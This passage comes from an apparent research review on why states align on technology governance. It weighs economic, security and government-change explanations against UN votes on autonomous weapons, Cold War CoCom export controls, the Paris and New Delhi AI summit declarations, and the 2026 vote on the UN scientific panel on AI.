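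*The Direct and Indirect Effects of the Belt and Road Initiative* (Li and Todo, 2025) finds that joining the initiative significantly increased a country's exports to China. If so, governments can benefit economically from the initiative without changing how they vote, which is a problem for the view that trade wins diplomatic support.

### Aid, debt and trade

Studies of financial ties give more mixed results than studies of membership. Lang and Steinert found that states receiving Chinese aid or financial bailouts were more likely to vote with China in the Human Rights Council on resolutions that weakened individual rights, but diplomatic visits and Confucius Institutes made no difference. Small shifts can matter in the 47-member council, which in October 2022 rejected a debate on abuses in Xinjiang by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions.

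China may give more to governments that already support it, which makes it hard to tell whether its money changes their positions. Steinwand (2024), in *Shifting political influence?*, tries to get around this by studying government debt defaults, which often follow outside shocks such as a stronger dollar. Steinwand compared each country's UN votes over time from 1990 to 2020 and removed changes that affected all countries in the same year. Governments that owed much more to China than to Western lenders moved away from China's positions when they defaulted. Steinwand argues that China rarely writes down debt, so these governments turn to the International Monetary Fund and Western creditors and vote in ways that might please them. On this evidence, economic need affects votes, but it can lead governments to side with the lenders they need next rather than those they already owe.

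Research on Africa also suggests that debt can damage relations. Durif, Monnier and Di Meglio (2024), in *Chinese official lending, infrastructure development and bilateral political alignment*, found that Chinese loans reduced African countries' voting agreement with China between 2000 and 2020, while trade and direct investment increased it. To separate the effect of loans from that of friendship, they predicted each country's loans from its existing Chinese debt as a share of GDP and used the predictions in place of the actual loans. This works only if existing debt affects votes solely through new loans, but Durif and colleagues argue that heavy debt itself makes governments wary of China. Their finding on trade and investment is also better evidence of correlation than of influence, because friendly governments may trade more.

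Amighini and Garcia-Herrero (2023), in *What really influences United Nations voting on Ukraine?*, found that trade with Russia played a significant role in the positions of Global South countries. Defence agreements with Russia and Belt and Road membership also mattered, so the results support both the economic and security explanations.

### The value of staying uncommitted

A state may do better by putting off the choice of a side, though the economic view has so far treated each state as choosing one. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, applies the idea of delay to "technological swing states", middle powers with substantial technical capacity that can't impose rules on others. They deal with both the United States and China, and committing to one could leave them with equipment, regulations and supply chains that are expensive to change.

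Whether a state does better by waiting to choose a camp depends on how likely each camp is to prevail and how much the state loses by delaying. Suppose a state that joins A's camp now gains 10 if A's technology prevails and loses 6 if B's does. If p is the chance that A prevails, joining now is worth 10p − 6(1 − p), or 16p − 6. A state that waits can join whichever camp prevails and gain 10 − c, where c is the loss from delay. Waiting is better whenever c is less than 16(1 − p). That limit is 8 when the odds are even, but only 1.6 when A is 90 percent likely to prevail, so joining early is then usually the better choice.

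Rival powers can discourage states from remaining uncommitted by writing the rules before those states join, or by denying them access to chips and markets.

Tran adds that even developers can't fully explain how their most complex AI models reach a result, so governments increasingly rely on audits and certificates to decide whether to trust a system. A middle power that both camps consider competent can supply them. Singapore, Tran's main example, can work with several powers at once because its strengths in data rules and certification cost less to adapt than a chip industry does. India instead tries to change what the talks are about, and used its 2023 G20 presidency to move the discussion of AI towards development. South Korea mostly delays. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, but it is an American ally, and it obtained temporary American waivers for its firms'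 Chinese plants. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw the waivers, a sign that Seoul had little control over the arrangement.

Tran's evidence consists of these three case studies. The paper borrows terms from network theory but does not measure any state's position in a network. Tran also does not claim that the three governments followed a deliberate strategy, which makes it hard to tell hedging from indecision. All three states gained something, so the cases show that staying uncommitted can benefit a state, but not how often it does. A fair test would include states that stayed uncommitted and were ignored.

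Standards bodies offer some further evidence. India, South Korea and Australia are all full members of the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI (SC 42). Tripathi finds that all three broadly support standards that protect rights, but that India and South Korea avoid criticising China in public because of their trade with it, while Australia criticises it more openly. Trade can't be the whole explanation, since China is Australia's largest export market. Tripathi relied on documents and did no interviews, so the account of what the three countries did in SC 42 is partly inference.

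### Whether a state's own industry matters more

Weak results for loans and Belt and Road membership count mainly against a crude version of the economic view, in which governments support other states in exchange for loans. Most governments probably care more about their own firms, and none of these studies measures what a state's industry would gain or lose from a particular standard. The trade figures used in the two studies of the 2012 telecommunications treaty don't measure this either, since a country can trade little with China and still have firms that compete with Huawei.

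Participation at the ITU fits the refined version. Members of the study group that discussed New IP made about 3,900 submissions between 2009 and 2020, and Tugendhat and Voo found that almost half came from China. The other most active countries were South Korea, Japan, France and the United States, all of which have large telecommunications industries. Eighteen African countries together made about 65, less than 2 percent. Countries that sell the technology evidently have more reason to shape its standards and more engineers to send. But the number of submissions doesn't show which side a country takes, and the five most active countries were often opponents.

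Relations between the United States and the EU also suggest that governments listen to their firms. The EU's AI Act sets binding requirements, while the American framework for managing AI risks is voluntary. American companies want to avoid testing their products twice, and European companies don't want competitors to benefit from looser rules. Tripathi argues that these concerns encouraged the two governments to make their approaches compatible. But Tripathi also cites shared values and rivalry with China, so this case can't show that commercial interests were decisive.

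In UN voting, a country's income seems to matter more than recent flows of money. Garcia-Herrero, Storella and Weil (2024), in *China's influence at the United Nations*, found that poorer countries voted much more like China than like the United States, and that this pattern stayed fairly stable as China's economic influence grew. Poorer countries share an interest in cheap technology and development aid, whoever provides them. They are also more often former colonies or autocracies, so income may be a proxy for the political beliefs discussed earlier.

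To test the refined version properly, researchers would need to record each state's patents, exports and installed equipment before a vote and compare them with its choice. If they infer a state's interests only after seeing its vote, the economic view can explain any result. This test is difficult for AI standards because ISO and IEC keep their votes secret, although written comments or ITU submissions could partly substitute for them.

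### What the view predicts for the exceptional cases

The economic view predicts that India's positions will vary by issue. India imports most of its advanced hardware and exports software services, so it should favour standards that let equipment from different suppliers work together and resist expensive certification for software. India did not back the Chinese proposals at the ITU, which Tripathi attributes partly to fear of foreign dominance. An economic explanation would be that India has little reason to help Chinese suppliers set the rules for the Indian market.

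Türkiye sells more to the EU than to any other market and has a customs union with it that covers industrial goods. Its companies should therefore want AI standards compatible with European ones, no matter how autocratic its government becomes. Türkiye could still vote against Western governments on UN texts that impose no costs on its exporters.

If economic interests drive alignment, South Korea would be expected to support Western technical standards, which its exporters need to meet, even as it joins the Netherlands in resisting chip controls. This view explains South Korea's support for the 2012 telecommunications treaty less well. South Korea was very active at the ITU and might gain from a stronger ITU, but the United States, Japan and France were also very active there, and none of them backed the treaty.

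If economic interest drives alignment, positions should change when industries and trade patterns do. A country that builds its own AI sector should start defending that sector's methods, even against its former suppliers. A change of government alone should matter much less, so this view does not easily explain the sudden change in American voting at the UN in 2025.

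## The view that security interests drive alignment

Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and several other governments agreed to stop selling Russia advanced chips and many other goods with military uses. Russia had become more dangerous, while the industries and constitutions of these countries had not changed since January. According to the security explanation, governments usually choose their positions on technology this way, based on who threatens them and who protects them.

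The strongest argument for this view is that a state can lose territory if it seriously misjudges an enemy, whereas an unfavourable standard costs some firms money. A government should therefore be willing to give up sales to keep an ally that protects it, and to refuse limits on weapons it expects to need. AI makes such choices common because the chips used to train chatbots can also train software that selects military targets, so trade rules often affect weapons too.

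### Threat, dependence and coercion

Two states share a threat when each would be safer if the same rival were weaker. They may then adopt the same position without a treaty or consultation between them. In alliance dependence, a state supports its protector's position because it wants the protection to continue, even if nobody has made a demand. In coercion, the stronger partner makes a demand and threatens to withhold something the weaker one needs, such as aid, arms, technology or access to its market.

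Suppose a government must decide whether to join an export control that would cost its firms 5. It joins if

t + p × g + s > 5

Here t is the safety a government gains by keeping the goods from a rival, g is the value of its protector's guarantee, p is the added risk of losing that guarantee if it refuses to join, and s is the penalty that a partner threatens. A government with t = 6 joins even without a guarantee or a threat. A government with t = 2 joins if its guarantee is worth 40 and refusing would raise the risk of losing it by 10 percentage points, which adds 4. A neutral state with t = 1 and no protector joins only if the penalty is greater than 4.

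All three governments join the same coalition, and their different reasons for joining show only when conditions change. The government that fears the rival will drop the control if the rival becomes less dangerous. The dependent ally will reconsider if its protector loses interest in the issue, and the neutral state will leave once it no longer expects to be penalized. Coercion is the hardest of the three reasons to observe because a government that gives way in time is never penalized, so recorded penalties are mostly cases in which coercion failed.

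### CoCom as a historical test

The longest record of allies bargaining over strategic technology comes from the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), the Cold War forerunner of the Wassenaar Arrangement. CoCom operated from 1950 to 1994 without a treaty. Its members were the NATO states except Iceland, plus Japan and, towards the end, Australia. They kept common lists of arms, nuclear goods and industrial goods that they would not freely sell to the Soviet bloc or China, and any member could veto an exception.

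The export-control lists grew and shrank with the fear of war. After the Korean War began in 1950, European governments accepted much longer lists than they had wanted. In 1954, the year after Stalin's death and the Korean armistice, members cut the lists heavily at Britain's urging. In 1957 Britain dropped the stricter rules for China, and most other members followed despite American objections. The allies depended on American protection throughout these years, so changes in the perceived threat explain the shifts better than dependence does.

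Michael Mastanduno's history of CoCom, the Western export-control committee, *Economic Containment* (1992), separates a strategic embargo, which withholds goods of direct military use, from economic warfare, which tries to weaken a rival's whole economy. The allies broadly supported the strategic embargo throughout the Cold War but accepted economic warfare only briefly, around the time of the Korean War. Mastanduno concluded that shared fear was not enough to make the embargo work and that the United States had to lead, by holding its own exporters to the rules and giving its allies convincing military reasons for controlling each item. In the 1970s the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member, and the others became less strict too.

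Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) explains why leadership and institutions might matter even among states that fear the same enemy. These states all benefit if none of them sells the enemy a machine tool, but a sale by one state adds little to the danger and is profitable for its firm, so every government is tempted to let its own firms sell. Martin analysed 99 cases of economic sanctions and found more cooperation when the leading state accepted high costs and when an international institution had called for the sanctions. Both made it more believable that the leader would persist. In CoCom, regular meetings also let each member check what the others were licensing.

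Coercion had mixed results. The US Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents kept making exceptions because cutting aid would have weakened allies whom the United States was arming. In June 1982 the Reagan administration barred European firms that used American technology from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their firms to honour their contracts, and the administration withdrew the rule in November. It had lifted the US embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, so it was asking Europeans to bear a cost that it had spared American farmers.

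Pressure worked better on Switzerland, which was neutral and had no American security guarantee to lose. It agreed in 1951 to limit strategic exports to the East because its industry needed American and West European supplies, so its case comes close to pure coercion. For most CoCom members, nobody can say how much each mechanism mattered, because they were allies of the United States and also feared the Soviet Union. Western firms also sold far less to the Soviet bloc than chip suppliers now sell to China, so CoCom is an uncertain guide to how allies will respond to Washington's current pressure on those suppliers.

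### Positions on autonomous weapons

If security interests drive states' positions anywhere, they should do so on export controls, which limit what a rival can buy, and on rules for autonomous weapons, which limit what a state's own forces may use. The usual count of states' positions on autonomous weapons comes from Automated Decision Research, which tracks them for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (Fleck, 2026) gives its January 2026 figures as 127 states in favour, 12 against and 53 without a clear position. The opponents were the United States, Britain, Australia, Belarus, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Poland, Russia and South Korea. By August the number in favour had reached 130, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).

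The totals are approximate because the campaign, which wants a treaty, decides how to classify each government's statements. They also simplify the issue. Fleck's title refers to a ban, but many supporters want a treaty that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that governments weigh many factors that rarely come up in the public debate, which can wrongly suggest that the only choice is for or against a binding treaty.

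General Assembly votes are a second measure of alignment. The resolutions are not identical, and the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes a few weeks before the full Assembly.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024, Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
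| 2025, Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026, committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The details of the 2025 vote come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), and those of the 2026 vote from The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. Britain, Australia, Estonia, Japan and South Korea all oppose a treaty in the campaign's count, yet none voted against the 2025 resolution or abstained. The resolution only called on states to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", so a government could accept it while still intending to resist binding rules.

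### The Geneva talks

Negotiators in Geneva work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons without settling whether it would be binding. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, reported that 76 states, 70 of them parties to the convention, supported moving to negotiations when the group finished in September. Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened the draft. The final version no longer mentioned the design and development of the weapons, ethical considerations, or the need for predictability. Removing design and development matters to military powers because they could then build and test such weapons before any of the rules applied.

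In November the parties met to decide what to do with the draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules, while the United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding text. Russia, without support from any other state, blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the role of observers such as the EU, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument over two more years, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

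The United States and Russia wanted similar limits on the outcome but did not negotiate as a coalition. According to *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a summary of the Guardian's reporting by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, diplomats said that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept.

### What the twelve opponents have in common

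The opponents in the January count are not all allies. Seven are the United States and its treaty allies, while Belarus and North Korea are allied with Russia. Israel works closely with the United States but has no defence treaty with it, and India has no alliance with either side. Some of these states, including the two Koreas, are preparing to fight each other. A common enemy therefore cannot explain their agreement.

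A looser version of the threat mechanism explains the votes better, though not fully. Estonia, Poland, South Korea, Israel and India each face an armed opponent nearby, and each may have decided independently that it will need these weapons. They would then vote alike because their situations are similar, not because they want to help one another. But Finland, Latvia and Lithuania also border Russia and are not among the twelve. The Philippines, which confronts Chinese ships in disputed waters, co-sponsored the 2025 resolution (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025).

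Some evidence suggests that dependence on an alliance affects states' positions. If NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines count as American allies, six of those 35 states oppose a treaty (17 percent), compared with five of the other 156 states counted (3 percent). Most allies, however, do not take the American position. Belgium co-sponsored the 2025 resolution and pressed for negotiations in Geneva the next year. None of the 35 allies joined the United States in voting against that resolution, although Poland and Türkiye abstained.

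The same thing happened with a separate 2025 resolution on military uses of AI, which passed by 167 to 5. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but now objected to "centralized control over a critical technology", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports. No treaty ally changed its vote to match, which agrees with the earlier finding that none of the main US allies changed their votes on any of the repeated UN resolutions that year.

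Dependence predicts the votes of Russia's partners slightly better. Belarus, which relies on Russian protection, voted with Moscow all four times. Mali and Niger also did so in 2023, when Mali's military government relied on Russian fighters and Niger's new junta was turning away from France. Neither was among the opponents in 2024, so the pattern did not last long outside Belarus.

These accounts contain no evidence that coercion produced the coalition. Neither Washington nor Moscow could have forced India to join them, and if Washington pressed its allies to oppose the UN resolutions, it failed. Private pressure may still have persuaded some governments to stay undecided, which has few drawbacks and attracts no attention.

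### The US Political Declaration and the Gulf states

Allies were much more willing to join the United States on a text that it had written. Washington launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, at the first of the international summits on responsible military AI. Governments that endorse it make a non-binding pledge to test military AI, keep its use within international law and have senior officials review the riskiest applications. Fleck counts over 60 supporters. They include most NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore, as well as states with weaker ties to Washington, such as Ireland, Malawi and Liberia. China, Russia and India have not endorsed it.

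The states that endorsed the declaration look much more like an alliance than the treaty's opponents do. But their endorsement is weak evidence of dependence, because the declaration mostly describes what Western armed forces say they already do. Belgium and Ireland endorsed it and still pressed for treaty negotiations in 2026, so endorsing the American declaration did not commit them to the American position on binding rules.

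An older example comes from Kusari and colleagues, who group countries by UN votes and income and observe that Gulf states moved towards the American voting group in the 1990s as their security ties with the United States grew. The timing fits the view that dependence on American protection influenced their votes, since the United States led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 and kept forces in the region afterwards. But this is an interpretation of the groups, not a test of what caused the shift. The end of the Cold War also changed the UN agenda and the alternatives to American protection in the same years.

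The groups also depend on income, so the method could place rich Gulf states closer to the United States partly because of their wealth, whatever their security ties. Closer ties have not produced agreement with the United States on autonomous weapons either. Saudi Arabia abstained in 2023, 2025 and 2026, joining neither the majority nor the American opposition.

### Whether military capability explains more

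Security interests may shape states' positions even if alliances have little to do with it. On this view, states oppose limits on weapons that they can build, and states that cannot build them want limits on everyone else. Ondřej Rosendorf studied what predicts support for a ban and treated that support as a response to expected military innovation. A passage from the conclusion, quoted on Altmetric, a site that tracks mentions of research, refers to an "asymmetry in preferences". Rosendorf argues that if campaigners insist on prohibition, it will be exceedingly difficult to bring in the countries that matter most, including Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Those four are among the leading developers of military technology and do not belong to a common alliance.

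Drawing on two historical cases and data on agreements since 1850, Canfil theorizes in *Controlling Tomorrow* that leading states refuse early limits unless they are unusually far-sighted and expect their lead to be short. Suppose each year of leading is worth 3 to a state, and each year after its rivals catch up is worth −2. Over ten years, with a lead lasting L years, it can expect 3L − 2(10 − L), or 5L − 20, without a ban. If a ban is worth 0, the state should prefer one only when L is less than 4. A state with no hope of leading, for which L is 0, would also prefer a ban.

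A vote on nuclear weapons fits the capability account closely. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against (France, Britain, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea), as did three of the other 184 UN members (Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic). France and Britain voted the same way as Russia and North Korea, and the United States was the only other NATO member to vote against.

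Capability is a less reliable guide to states' positions on autonomous weapons. Ukraine uses AI in its drones and abstained in 2024, but Antena 3 lists both Ukraine and China among the states open to a new protocol in 2026. China has said that a treaty is the "appropriate means" to regulate these weapons, according to *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide to national positions from the Future of Life Institute, which supports a treaty. Yet China keeps abstaining at the UN. It has also proposed defining the weapons narrowly, as systems that nobody can stop once they are running. A treaty with that definition might cover few real weapons, so a capable state could support it without giving up much.

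Reports conflict on France and Germany, both major arms producers. Antena 3 lists them among the powers that opposed a binding law in November 2026, while IBTimes UK, citing NPR, counts them among at least 50 countries that wanted a timetable for negotiating one. The conflict may be partly a matter of wording, since France said in 2023 that it was ready to negotiate measures without defining the final instrument.

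Capability and threat are also hard to separate, because states that feel threatened invest in weapons. South Korea builds advanced arms largely because of North Korea. Even so, the votes suggest that what a state expects its own forces to need predicts its position on weapons better than what its protector wants. Export controls may work differently, because the protector often supplies the technology and can threaten to withhold it.

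### Türkiye, India, South Korea and the Netherlands

NATO membership should keep Türkiye near Western positions on texts that don't restrict its forces, but its drone industry should make it resist texts that do. Its record on autonomous weapons is consistent with this. It told the UN that humans must stay in the decision loop, but it abstained in UN votes on these weapons in 2023 and 2025 and, according to Antena 3, argued against a binding law in 2026. Coercion has worked poorly on Türkiye. In 2019 it took delivery of Russian air-defence missiles despite a US threat to exclude it from the F-35 fighter programme, and the United States then excluded it.

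India has no protector, but it fears China. The threat mechanism predicts that it will welcome limits on Chinese access to advanced chips and refuse limits on its own weapons. India has called a treaty on autonomous weapons "premature" and warned of a wider "technology gap" between states. It voted against the 2023 resolution but not against the later ones. India also relies on Russian arms, which gives it a reason to avoid confronting Moscow, so it may cooperate with the United States on China while declining to join texts aimed at Russia.

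Threat and dependence push South Korea in different directions on chip controls. The country fears North Korea most, and denying memory chips to China does little to reduce that danger. But it also hosts American troops, and its dependence on them should lead it to cooperate if Washington makes the issue important enough. Dependence did not prevent South Korea, Türkiye or Saudi Arabia from backing the 2012 telecommunications treaty against American wishes, so a protector's influence evidently depends on how much the protector cares about the issue.

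The Netherlands has a more immediate reason to fear Russia than China. In 2022 its government told parliament that it remained committed to a protocol on autonomous weapons, despite American resistance to binding rules. Shared threat alone is therefore a doubtful explanation if the Netherlands restricts sales of chip-making machines to China. A government acting out of dependence on the United States or under American pressure would be expected to ask for exemptions and to relax the controls once that pressure ended. Keeping them in place afterward would be good evidence that the government had itself come to see China as a threat.

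## Who sided with whom in UN votes and summit declarations on civilian AI

Governments have agreed on several texts about civilian AI since 2024, most of them without a vote. A government's military plans should matter less here than in the talks on autonomous weapons, so these texts are a fairer test of the values and economic explanations. But supporting them required very little of most governments, so the evidence is weaker.

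| Date | Text | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | US-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | No vote (55 first sponsors) | None recorded | None recorded |
| July 2024 | China-led resolution on AI capacity-building | No vote (28 first sponsors) | None recorded | None recorded |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed | United States and Britain declined to sign | – |
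| August 2025 | Resolution creating a UN scientific panel and a dialogue on AI | No vote | None recorded | None recorded |
| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | 117 | 2 (Paraguay, United States) | 2 (Tunisia, Ukraine) |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency endorsed | – | – |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on the panel and dialogue (committee vote) | 79 | 57 | 47 |

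The last row relies on press reports that differ on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release, gives 47, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* gives 42.

### The two resolutions of 2024

The Biden administration spent nearly four months negotiating the first of these texts. Sullivan (2024), then the US national security adviser, said the administration went to the General Assembly to have "a truly global conversation" about AI. China's resolution followed on 1 July and dealt with capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use AI.

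The UN General Assembly adopted both the American and the Chinese resolutions on AI by consensus, but each draft listed its first sponsors, the governments that put their names to it before publication. The American draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), had 55, and the Chinese draft, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), had 28. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were first sponsors of both.

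The American list closely follows alliances. Of the 35 US treaty allies counted in the weapons votes, 27 (77 percent) were first sponsors, compared with 27 of the other 157 UN members (17 percent). No ally was on the Chinese list. But most of these allies are also rich democracies, so regime type predicts much the same list.

The exceptions don't clearly favour either explanation. Türkiye, Jordan, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates, which have defence ties with the United States but are not liberal democracies, sponsored the American draft, as the security explanation predicts. But Egypt, which receives American military aid, and Qatar, which hosts a large American air base, sponsored the Chinese one. Brazil, Ireland and South Africa, which are democracies without an American alliance, backed the American draft, as the values explanation predicts, but Indonesia, also a democracy without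 an American alliance, backed the Chinese one.

Economic interest explains who sponsored the Chinese resolution fairly well, since nearly all its sponsors were developing countries that stood to gain from capacity-building. It explains sponsorship of the American resolution less well, since about 20 members of the G77 sponsored that one. They did so partly because American negotiators had put much of what they wanted into the text. Both resolutions begin their list of commitments with a pledge to close AI divides "between and within countries", and both mention the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". The Chinese draft also repeats the American definition of trustworthy AI almost word for word.

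Only the American text calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. Only the Chinese text calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that China could cite against American chip controls. Despite these differences, each power accepted the other's text.

By the time the General Assembly adopted the two resolutions, their sponsors largely overlapped. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) counted 123 other countries, including China, as sponsors of the American resolution, and Fortune (2024) reported over 140 sponsors for the Chinese one. Since the Assembly has 193 members, at least 72 states sponsored both (124 + 141 − 193). The first lists of sponsors therefore show which governments each power could recruit early, and perhaps whom it asked first. They don't show two opposed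 camps, although both resolutions later gave rise to informal "groups of friends" among the delegations.

### Paris and New Delhi

China and India signed the final statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, while the United States and Britain did not. Of the 35 US treaty allies, 28 signed, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and every EU member in NATO (AI Action Summit, 2025).

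The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all delegations approved the EU's endorsement together, four days before the summit opened. The 27 EU members are therefore not independent evidence, and counting them as one reduces the 58 countries to 32 decisions.

None of the three explanations predicted this line-up. Shared values should have kept the United States with the European democracies, and security dependence should have kept more of its allies from signing. The economic explanation does slightly better, because the signatories wanted to avoid "market concentration" in AI and the firms most likely to be affected were American. The signatories also favoured open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and Chinese firms had released some of the best. But American firms also led the industry in 2024, when their government was asking all countries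 to support a resolution on AI.

The United States and Britain may have refused to sign for different reasons. Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate reason, and that a spokesperson for the British prime minister said Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that Britain also complained that the statement offered little on global governance. The American government later complained of too much global governance, so it would probably be a mistake to count the two refusals as agreement.

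A year later both countries endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Fortune (2026) reported that it was published on a Saturday night, a day later than expected, with American and Chinese endorsements. The list published by the AI Impact Summit (2026) also includes Russia and Ukraine, as well as Israel and Iran. By 24 February the list had grown to 91 countries and organisations, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

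The US administration that endorsed the New Delhi declaration had refused the Paris statement, so the wording probably explains the change. In Paris, signatories reaffirmed their commitment to a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI, and mentioned human rights, gender equality and market concentration. The New Delhi declaration omits all of these. It instead promises to respect national sovereignty, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times, compared with once in the Paris text. Russia, Ukraine, Iran and the United States all endorsed it in the same week, so it is almost useless for telling coalitions apart. India, as host and penholder (the state that drafts a text and manages its amendments), got nearly everyone to sign by leaving out whatever the largest powers disputed.

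### The vote on the scientific panel

The UN panel that the United States avoided endorsing in Paris was to consist of 40 experts who would report each year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 without a vote, together with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments. The United States did not ask for a vote on that resolution, but at the same meeting it did ask for one on a routine text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, that text passed by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions, and the United States cast the only vote against it.

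The United States hardened its position on the panel within weeks. In September, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members whom the Secretary-General had recommended. The United States had requested a recorded vote. Paraguay joined it in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 member states have no recorded vote. AP reported that America's allies in Europe, Asia and elsewhere voted with China and Russia.

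The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She also warned that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies, and objected to how the UN had chosen the panel's members. The Secretary-General said that the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. They include two Americans and two Chinese.

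Ukraine supported the UN's AI panel but abstained from the vote on it because it objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate cited Neznamov's links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, as a possible conflict of interest. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* lists Ukraine among the countries that joined the EU's statement welcoming the panel. A method that scores an abstention as half a disagreement would place Ukraine midway between Washington and Brussels on AI governance, although it agreed with Brussels. The threat mechanism explains the abstention well, because Ukraine was reacting to the country that had invaded it.

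The UN's account doesn't explain the positions of Paraguay or Tunisia. A general closeness to Washington may explain Paraguay's vote, though this is a guess. Paraguay had also voted with the United States in December 2025 on an unrelated text about Israel's obligations in the Palestinian territories, according to the roll call reproduced by Human Rights Voices. It is one of the few states that recognise Taiwan instead of China, but none of the others voted against the panel.

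Dependence on American protection explains very little, since none of the US treaty allies voted no. South Korea, Australia and Canada joined the EU's statement, as did Israel, which had sided with the United States against the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. Shared political values explain little for the same reason. The economic view does predict that the country with the leading AI firms will resist outside rules, and Lovelace spoke of technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. But it can't easily explain why the United States let the Assembly create the panel six months earlier, when American firms were in much the same position.

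The panel vote may reflect American attitudes to the UN as much as to AI, since opposition by only a few states was common in that session. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly, 80th session* (2026) lists dozens of votes with only one to three states against. On 10 March, even a resolution on International Coffee Day went to a vote, passing 150 to 1. Good Authority's count of switched American votes in 2025 is consistent with this pattern.

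The absences also make the margin less impressive. The 117 votes were 97 percent of those recorded but only 61 percent of the membership. The total of 121 was low for that session, in which many December votes drew about 180 states and three on 10 March drew between 144 and 152. Some of the missing governments may have owed too much in dues to vote. Others may have wanted to avoid antagonizing the United States, or had no delegate present.

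### Change of government as an explanation

A fourth explanation is that a change of government in one large state moves its position even when its culture, trade and alliances stay the same. The United States declined the Paris statement three weeks after a new president took office in January 2025, although it kept the same constitution, alliances and broadly the same industries between March 2024 and February 2026.

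Suppose a state's position on a text depends on its lasting traits, the government in office, and the text itself. Comparing one state under two governments holds its lasting traits constant. The American record then makes it possible to roughly separate the effects of the government and the text.

| | Under Biden | Under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Texts without a new UN body | Led the March 2024 resolution and accepted China's | Endorsed the New Delhi declaration |
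| Texts with the UN panel | Accepted the 2024 Global Digital Compact, which promised the panel | Declined the Paris statement, let the panel's creation pass, voted against its members |

The two US administrations behaved alike on texts that did not involve a new UN body, but mostly differed on texts that involved the panel. The change of government therefore seems to have altered the US view of UN institutions more than US willingness to sign general principles. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan aims to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and that Kratsios's remarks suggest a wish to reduce the overall role of those bodies.

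The August 2025 resolution is an exception, because the same administration let it pass. The White House may not yet have settled its policy, or its diplomats may have thought the text harmless until the UN began appointing people. Either way, knowing who was president was not enough to predict the US position that month.

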